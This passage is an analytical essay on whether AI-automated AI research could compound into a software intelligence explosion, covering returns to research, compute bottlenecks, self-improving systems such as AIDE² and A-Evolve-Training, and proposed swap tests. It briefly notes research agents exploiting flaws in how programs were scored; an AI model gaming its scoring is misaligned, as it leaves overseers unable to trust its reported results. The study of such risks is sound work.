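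None of this would show directly what would happen without AI. To find that out, a company could run a randomised trial. It would register its planned projects in advance, so that nobody could hold any back, then randomly choose some teams to work for a month with an AI model from a year earlier. Independent reviewers would compare what each team had achieved, without knowing which teams had used the older model. If the best agents are worth 40% of a team's headcount, as OpenAI's staff suggest, restricting 5% of teams would reduce the company's research capacity by about 2% for that month.

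## Whether gains from automated research would compound

A laboratory could double its pace once by having AI do most of the coding, and then stay at the new pace. Its gains would compound only if each better model sped up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists can state this condition exactly, but they have little data to test it.

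### The feedback loop

Software efficiency is how much a laboratory gets out of its computers. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled. Let $r$ be the number of times it doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. With $A$ for software efficiency and $R$ for total research,

$$A \propto R^{\,r}$$

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the laboratory gets no new hardware. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last one. It therefore takes

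$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |

If $r$ stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. That is impossible, so $r$ would eventually have to fall as the best improvements ran out. Even with $r$ below 1, progress could jump sharply when AI first took over the research, because the laboratory would suddenly have far more researchers. Progress would then slow down unless the laboratory bought more chips.

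### Estimates of the return to research

Cunningham and colleagues estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. They take both to have tripled each year, so each doubling of effort brought one doubling of efficiency. That puts $r$ at 1, the borderline between progress speeding up and slowing down.

Both growth rates are uncertain, however. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates for software efficiency, some of which cover only pretraining. The table shows the value of $r$ that each estimate implies if research effort tripled every year.

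| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, leading models) | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.1 | 0.70 |

Estimates of research effort vary too. Staff at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but outsiders don't know how much laboratories spend on staff and chips. If effort only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, $r$ would be about 1.6.

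Past growth rates are also a poor guide to the present, because laboratories have begun to use AI as a research input on a large scale. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. According to a company chart reproduced in Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used about $50 of AI a day in April and $600 in late August. During such a surge, the extra input could speed up progress even if $r$ were low.

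Two of the best-known analyses, both published by the research organisation Forethought, are Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, and Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Both rely heavily on the same set of estimates from 2024, so they are not independent evidence about $r$. A reader of the second paper complained on LessWrong that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better founded than they are.

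Researchers at Epoch AI argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) that experts disagree mainly because strong evidence is lacking, and that all the empirical work so far has used flawed data and models.

The first two rows of the table point to a deeper problem, which is that an $r$ measured while compute was growing fast may be too high for a laboratory with fixed hardware. If pretraining methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones, some improvements help only at large scale. In the extreme case, a better method achieves nothing until the laboratory has enough compute to use it. On the other hand, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected more compute every year. If they had expected fixed hardware, they might have found other methods that suited it.

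### While people still do part of the research

The formula for $r$ assumes that AI already does everything. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when a better model can help by making AI labour cheaper or by taking over tasks that only people could do before. Making AI labour cheaper without automating more tasks helps less and less, as in Amdahl's law.

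Automating more tasks raises the limit on how much output can grow. If a new model cuts the human share of the work from 5% to 2.5%, the largest possible gain in output rises from 20-fold to 40-fold. For gains to keep compounding while people still do some of the work, each new model has to take over part of what they do. Greater software efficiency doesn't guarantee that, because the remaining tasks may be the ones that AI is worst at.

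Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate how strong the feedback is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If $r$ is 1, that gain must in turn double research effort, or progress will slow when staff and compute stop growing. This requires about 15% more research effort for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff became four times as productive between the two releases, as they reported in the spring, their productivity rose only about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by just under half. Researchers' labour is only one input to research, so the effect on total effort was probably smaller.

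So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period, but the margin is narrow compared with the uncertainty. With an $r$ of 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 10%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Lifland and colleagues infer that recent points have each been worth more than earlier ones. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because the company's staff and computing power were growing too.

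### Compute as a limit

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most of the new researchers might be left waiting for results.

Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, which describes how easily a laboratory can use more of one input to make up for having less of another. If labour $L$ and research compute $K$ count equally, research output is

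$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Suppose labour ($L$), compute and output all start at 1, and compute stays fixed. At $\sigma=0.5$, output is $2L/(L+1)$, which never exceeds 2 however large $L$ gets. At $\sigma=1$, output is $\sqrt{L}$, which has no upper limit.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour | Labour needed for 1.7 times the output |
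|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 5.7 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit | 2.9 times |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit | 2.6 times |

The last column uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. A 1.7-fold gain is possible in all three rows, so even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that a laboratory could speed up progress much more than twofold without more compute.

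Limited compute also raises the value of $r$ that a laboratory needs for each doubling to take less time than the last. At $\sigma=1$ with a fixed number of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only 1.4 times as fast, so the doublings get shorter only if $r$ is above 2. At $r=1.2$, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last, instead of the 11% less time it would take if compute were not a constraint.

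The requirement is even harder to meet when $\sigma$ is below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that progress could then keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one so much easier that a fixed group of human researchers would make faster and faster progress without any AI. They consider this fairly implausible.

These calculations hold hardware fixed, but better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. This feedback loop could keep progress accelerating when software improvements alone couldn't. It is slower, though, because companies have to earn or raise the money and then wait for factories and data centres to be built.

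### Why estimates of substitution disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads companies to use more than 1% more of it per employee, the elasticity is above 1. They estimated it at 2.58, which would mean a shortage of chips needn't stop an explosion.

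But leading models also became much larger, so a realistic experiment needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate that counts experiments close in size to the leading models, instead of raw compute. The price of each experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The estimated elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

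The data are too weak to choose between these answers. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year which implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs.

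A wrong ratio would distort the estimates only if the ratio had changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. They in effect assumed that the number of large experiments a company could afford never changed. Their first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when they calculated the price of compute another way.

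A laboratory could get a better answer by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labour to keep the cost down. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Getting more from each experiment

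People who think a software-only explosion is possible reply that better researchers would need less compute. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments, of which ten lead to improvements. If its AI researchers could recognise half the failures in advance, they would get the same ten improvements from 55 experiments. There is some evidence for such savings, since on *TasteVal*'s fixed problems Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best human expert. But the savings are limited, because even researchers who never ran a failed experiment would need to run the ten that worked.

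Small experiments might save much more compute. If researchers could reliably predict how a method would perform in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they could run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one at full size. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to make such predictions makes research more productive but doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

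Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If each doubling of software efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments the same chips could run, labour and compute would in effect grow together, and $r$ would again need to exceed only 1.

Whether that happens depends on what laboratories do with the savings. If a company uses them to train a more capable model with the same amount of compute, it will still need experiments of the same size to find out what works in that model, so its chips can run no more experiments than before. The reply is therefore most convincing for improvements that researchers can find in small models, and the gap between the growth rates for small and large models suggests that many past improvements were not of that kind.

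### Small systems that improve themselves

Developers have already built small versions of this loop, though the improved system is not always better at making the next improvement.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program, scores each new version automatically and keeps building on promising ones. It has found a faster method of multiplying matrices, and Whitfill and Wu report that its discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on language models, so that saving feeds back into its own development, but only weakly, since halving the training time would take about 69 such savings. The result also isn't evidence that AlphaEvolve became better at finding algorithms, because it was searching for better algorithms rather than a better version of itself.

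Gains of this kind can also run out quickly. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new networks. Progress would then speed up for a while and stall once the parts that AI couldn't improve made up most of the cost.

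The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to self-improvement because it is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It tests the new versions on programming tasks and keeps the successful ones in an archive. As *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) explains, the archive lets several lines of development continue at once, and each modified agent can take part in the next round of changes. An agent that programs better should also be better at modifying its own code, but people wrote the part of the system that directs how it improves, and that part never changes.

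The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a successor that can rewrite this part too. Its score on a coding test rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same as the original system's. It reached 71% on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, a task where the original scored close to zero without manual changes.

So letting a system edit its own method of improvement can help, particularly outside programming. But when the researchers tested whether that method worked better on new tasks, they transferred the agent that did the tasks along with the part that improved it, so either could have caused the gain, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*.

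### Weco's AIDE²

AIDE², which Weco AI announced in July 2026, improves an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs for machine learning and other tasks within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a rewrite if the new version scores better on data that the research agent never sees.

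In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The changes included much shorter prompts and a better way to divide effort between new and existing ideas. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop testing 99 useless changes would accept about four of them on average, because random variation would make some look better than every earlier version. Better evidence is that the final agent matched or beat the engineers' version on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. One of these, on weather forecasting, was unlike any task used in the run. The agent also became less likely to exploit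 flaws in how programs were scored.

The engineers' agent ran the outer loop throughout, though, so AIDE² was improving a research agent but not the agent that made the improvements. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent in the same role. Both began with the same inner agent and had three runs of 50 steps.

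The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the comparison inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. AIDE² had clearly become better at research tasks but may not have become better at improving research agents.

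### A-Evolve-Training and other loops

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) set an Amazon system of the same name to improve the reasoning of a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, for a public competition. In each of four rounds, eight copies of an agent ran in parallel, one to measure the baseline and seven to try different changes. Another agent then studied the results and rewrote the search policy, the instructions for what to try next.

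The model's score on the public leaderboard was 0.80 at the start and 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86 after the four rounds. The best human entry at the time had 0.87. In the third round, the score on the system's own internal test jumped from 0.84 to 0.93, while the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. In response, the system stopped maximising the internal score, which is a real improvement in how it searched. The jump also shows the risk of relying on tests that are easy to run, because a laboratory that used only the internal score would have mistaken a gain of 0.01 for a gain of 0.09.

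The scores don't show compounding, since the gains shrank from two points a round to one. That doesn't rule it out, because gains are harder to make near the top of a scale. But every round restarted from the same original model, and only the search policy and a record of findings carried over. Shi and colleagues had tried letting agents build on each other's unfinished work, and found that hidden errors accumulated along with the improvements. They never used the model they were training as a researcher, so its better reasoning couldn't help with the next round. They have also run the experiment only once.

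Other recent systems show similar limits. *The Trinity* (2026) describes a system for agents that work with images as well as text. On tests it hadn't trained for, its average score rose by 15.6 points in the first round and by only 6.4 in the next three combined. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited its own parameters directly and gained up to 6.6 points on a mathematics test. Each session began with the original parameters, so the gains couldn't accumulate from one session to the next.

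### How to test for compounding

Rising scores alone can't show that gains compound, because the system making the improvements and the model it is improving usually change together. A later system might progress faster only because its starting model has more obvious faults. It might also progress more slowly despite being better at research, because the easy improvements are gone. To separate these effects, researchers can give an earlier and a later version of the system the same starting model and the same budget, then compare the results on hidden tests.

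Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test and found that few developers run one. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 26 claimed that the system had become better at making improvements. Only four of those 26 ran a swap test with equal budgets. In one of the four, the updated version of a system called MetaRSI added 7.2 points to the starting system, while the original version added 4.9. This is good evidence that a system became better at improving AI once, but compounding would require further steps.

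Compounding would also require the system to improve faster than the work gets harder. Measuring this takes more than one starting model. A laboratory could save three successive versions of its automated research system, along with the model each one started from. It would then have every version improve every model by the same amount, and record how much compute each run used. The table gives invented results.

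| Research system | Compute to improve model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 130 | 169 |
| Second version | 70 | 91 | 118 |
| Third version | 49 | 64 | 83 |

In this example, each model takes 30% more compute to improve than the one before if the same system does the work, and each new version of the system needs 30% less compute than the last for the same job. The compute the laboratory needs for each round follows the diagonal, falling from 100 to 91 to 83, so its gains are compounding. If each version needed only 15% less compute, the diagonal would rise from 100 to about 111 and then 122. The system would still be getting better at research, but each round would take longer than the last on the same hardware.

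The laboratory would have to run every combination several times, since three runs were too few to settle the AIDE² comparison. It would also have to keep people from helping, count the compute spent on creating each version, and repeat at least part of the test on large models. A test of three versions could show only that compounding had begun, because $r$ might still fall below the required level as the easiest improvements ran out.

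## Whether research automation needs human-like learning

When the easy improvements to current methods run out, AI researchers will need new ones, and a method that learned from far less data would be among the most valuable. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says the AI labs plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve this problem of sample efficiency. The plan works only if systems that learn inefficiently can do the research.

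Patel (2025) had argued earlier, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that if a human-like learner were close, there would be little point in training models on tasks with checkable answers. The plan may resolve this puzzle, because a company might need the skills this training teaches to find the better learner.

### Why inefficient learners might be enough

Inefficient training can be worth its cost in research, as in other jobs, because agents use each skill so many times. If teaching agents to diagnose failed training runs cost $100 million and they diagnosed 10 million runs, the teaching would add only $10 to the cost of each diagnosis.

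Agents can also practise research many times when a program can score the results. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), an agent learned by proposing changes to the NanoGPT speedrun program, and a separate model wrote those changes into the code. In the same amount of time, the paper's method produced lower errors than standard reinforcement learning. The experiment compared two ways of training an agent, so it doesn't show how good the agent became by human standards.

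Many improvements are quick to test. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent edit the training program of nanochat, his small open-source language model. The agent trained a model for five minutes after each edit and kept the edit if the error fell. According to *Paper-to-Agent + Autonomous Experimentation* (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements that also worked in a larger model. Together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy predicts that every leading laboratory will have agents tune small models and try the best ideas on larger ones, and he thinks doing this at scale is "just engineering" (Fortune, 2026).

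The history of the speedrun suggests that such work can achieve large gains. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that had cut the contest's training time 31-fold by March. Fairly shallow or moderately difficult contributions, such as adopting a new software library, accounted for a 21-fold speed-up, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. However, developers have since used the best-known deep idea, an optimizer called Muon, to train much larger models. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters.

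### Why they might not be

People develop research taste partly by seeing which ideas work in large models, and those examples are scarce. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports that training a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip. Training compute grows with model size and the amount of text. The table shows how many examples a laboratory could produce if it used 100,000 of these chips only for this purpose.

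| Model size and amount of text | Chip-hours per example | Examples from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 45 | 53,000 a day |
| Both 100 times larger | 450,000 | 5 a day |
| Both 1,000 times larger | 45 million | 19 a year |

Agents could therefore practise on tens of thousands of small experiments a day but only a handful of very large ones a year. A learner that needs hundreds of examples would have to rely on small experiments, whose results can be misleading. The paper's solution is to have another language model simulate the results of experiments, so that practice takes far fewer resources. But the simulator learned from past research, so it may be least reliable for methods unlike any in that research.

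The same problem is worse for discoveries on the scale of the transformer. There have been too few for a model to practise making them, and a laboratory can't spread the cost of training a model for such discoveries over millions of uses.

A better learning method may also look worse in small tests. Suppose an existing method has an error of 1.0 in a small test, and its error falls by 10% each time compute grows tenfold. A new method starts at 1.2, but its error falls by 20%. With ten times the compute, the old method still has the lower error (0.90 versus 0.96). With 100 times, the new method does (0.77 versus 0.81). An agent that kept only the methods that did best in small tests would discard the new one. Comparing trends across several sizes would help, although trends don't always continue. The problem matters because, according to research that METR cites, the biggest efficiency gains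 have come from innovations that help more at larger scales.

Tom Reed (2026) makes a different objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that automated researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which continual-learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on. He adds that better sample efficiency is useless where there is no relevant data, which he thinks is true of most jobs. His second point is about how soon AI could do those jobs, and a fast learner could collect the data on the job. His first point is less convincing for short tasks, because a laboratory could invent programming languages and games and count how many exercises each method needs to learn them. It is stronger for learning that takes months, because nobody can test such learning quickly.

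### What agents change when they improve training

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents asked to improve a training algorithm really change how a model learns. For each of ten existing research projects, an agent had four hours on one chip to rewrite the code. Chi and colleagues then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a test that the agent couldn't run.

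The results are on a scale where 0 is a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 is the project's original method, and 1 is the best possible score. The average was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent did worse than the original code or produced no usable model. The low average is hard to interpret because on many tasks no method could get near a perfect score with such small models.

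Of 263 submissions in which agents made a classifiable change, 141 altered only how training ran, such as how long it lasted or which saved copy of the model to keep. The other 122 altered how the model learned, through its objective, feedback, optimizer or data. These 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made these deeper changes more often, which probably explains part of the difference. When agents spent more effort on reasoning, the share of deeper changes rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

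Even the most successful deeper changes mostly used known techniques. On one task, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved board puzzles 17% of the time. Several agents wrote programs to calculate the best moves and trained the model to copy those moves, which raised its success rate to 100%. This method works only when a program can calculate the right answer. The best agent raised the score on competitive programming from 12.7% to 13.8%, and on competition mathematics from 43.6% to 44.9%. These two tasks are closer to what laboratories train their models to do, so they are a better guide to how much agents could help laboratories.

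### Agents in training contests

Agents have improved quickly at these contests. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), they struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with hints. By early 2026 they were setting records, though mostly through small refinements. The table shows Karpathy's results alongside those from *Aster* (2026), *AutoScientists* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Autoresearch for data*.

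| Agents | Result | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's, on nanochat | 11% less training time | Known fixes that nobody had yet applied there |
| *AutoScientists*, on nanochat | Error down from 0.998 to 0.978 | Halving the batch size gave about half of it |
| *Aster*, on the speedrun | Training time down from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds | More efficient use of the chips' memory |
| Hugging Face's, on a model for images and text | Average score up from 58.8% to 62.8% | A better mixture of training data |

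Hugging Face's result is impressive because its staff had already used more than 200,000 chip-hours on the mixture that the agent beat. *AutoData* (2026) likewise found ways of selecting text that beat human-designed ones and carried over to several larger sizes. Agents also change the design of the network, not just its settings, as they did in at least 13% of the 1,197 trials in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026). But none of these results is a new way of learning.

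One version of the NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to testing for a method that learns from less text. It allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. Because the model and data are fixed, a method that needs fewer steps also needs less text. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let Claude and Codex agents attempt this version for two weeks. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments, and Claude briefly held the record at 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for people. However, people intervened about 100 times, and the agents depended on new ideas that human competitors had published. When the company required the agents to propose genuinely new ideas, none beat the starting point.

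Later in the year the company gave 18 newer models the same contest without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in nearly nine days. That is 82% of the way to the human record of 2,600 and requires 17% less text. Again, no model found a fundamentally new method.

The stronger models did show better research taste. In the May experiment, agents sometimes abandoned a new optimizer without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together, and one late retest of an earlier idea saved 31 steps. Such judgement could keep an agent from discarding a new learning method too early. The models learned this judgement without human-like sample efficiency, at least for experiments with quick results.

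The lack of new methods found by AI agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because people rarely find new methods either. METR judged that a third of the speedrun records after the first 20 involved an invented idea, while none of the four credited to AI did. If agents invented ideas as often as people, there would still be a 20% chance that none of their four records involved one.

The contest may also reward the wrong methods. *q0* (2026) describes the Slowrun, which instead fixes the text at 100 million tokens and allows unlimited computation. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports matching a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency, by training and combining several 1.8-billion-parameter models. This method would be ruled out in a speed contest because it needs extra computation. The data savings that agents have found are small by comparison.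 Fable 5's was about 1.2-fold, and the autonomous system at the top of the BabyLM ranking is only just ahead of the next team.

A contest like the Slowrun would be a good test of the laboratories' plan, because it clearly measures progress on sample efficiency. Agents could work without internet access, and the organisers could check whether their gains grew with model size. The organisers would also need to test the models on unfamiliar skills, because a low error on web text wouldn't prove that a model could learn a new job quickly.

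### Three possible outcomes

**Automation without human-like learning.** Agents could take over nearly all AI research while models still needed enormous amounts of data for each new skill. A commenter on Knoche's exchange with Byrnes calls this a "hobbled" AGI, which would learn deep skills slowly and so would not quickly lead to superintelligence. Companies would have to collect data for one occupation after another, as Reed expects. Agents that kept improving with larger budgets as well as people do would be one sign of this outcome. METR (2026) says in a July note that if this held across leading AI research, the research would count as automated by many definitions. It would have been automated without human-like learning if the agents' models still needed far more exercises than people to learn an invented language.

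Current evidence best fits the early stages of this outcome. Agents already find useful improvements by practising and testing on a huge scale, and their research taste is improving on problems with clear scores.

Automated researchers might discover human-like learning themselves, either through a single new algorithm or by combining many small gains. If the real gap in sample efficiency were 100-fold, 25 improvements as large as Fable 5's would close it if their effects multiplied. In practice, the improvements would probably overlap and get harder to find. A new method could spread quickly, as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did when it became central to every leading model during 2025. Human-like learning would also remove one of the main obstacles to automating the rest of research, because a system that learned from few examples could acquire research taste from a handful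 of large training runs. The sudden jump Byrnes describes would then be much more plausible, even if he is wrong that language models can't lead to it.

**Automation might stall without human-like learning.** Agents might use up the improvements that are quick to test and fail to learn the judgement the rest require. The May contest was a small example, since the agents needed new ideas from people to keep setting records. Research would still be faster than before AI, but its pace would depend on how often people had good ideas. The stall might not last, because people could find the missing method themselves, and agents would make it much quicker to test.
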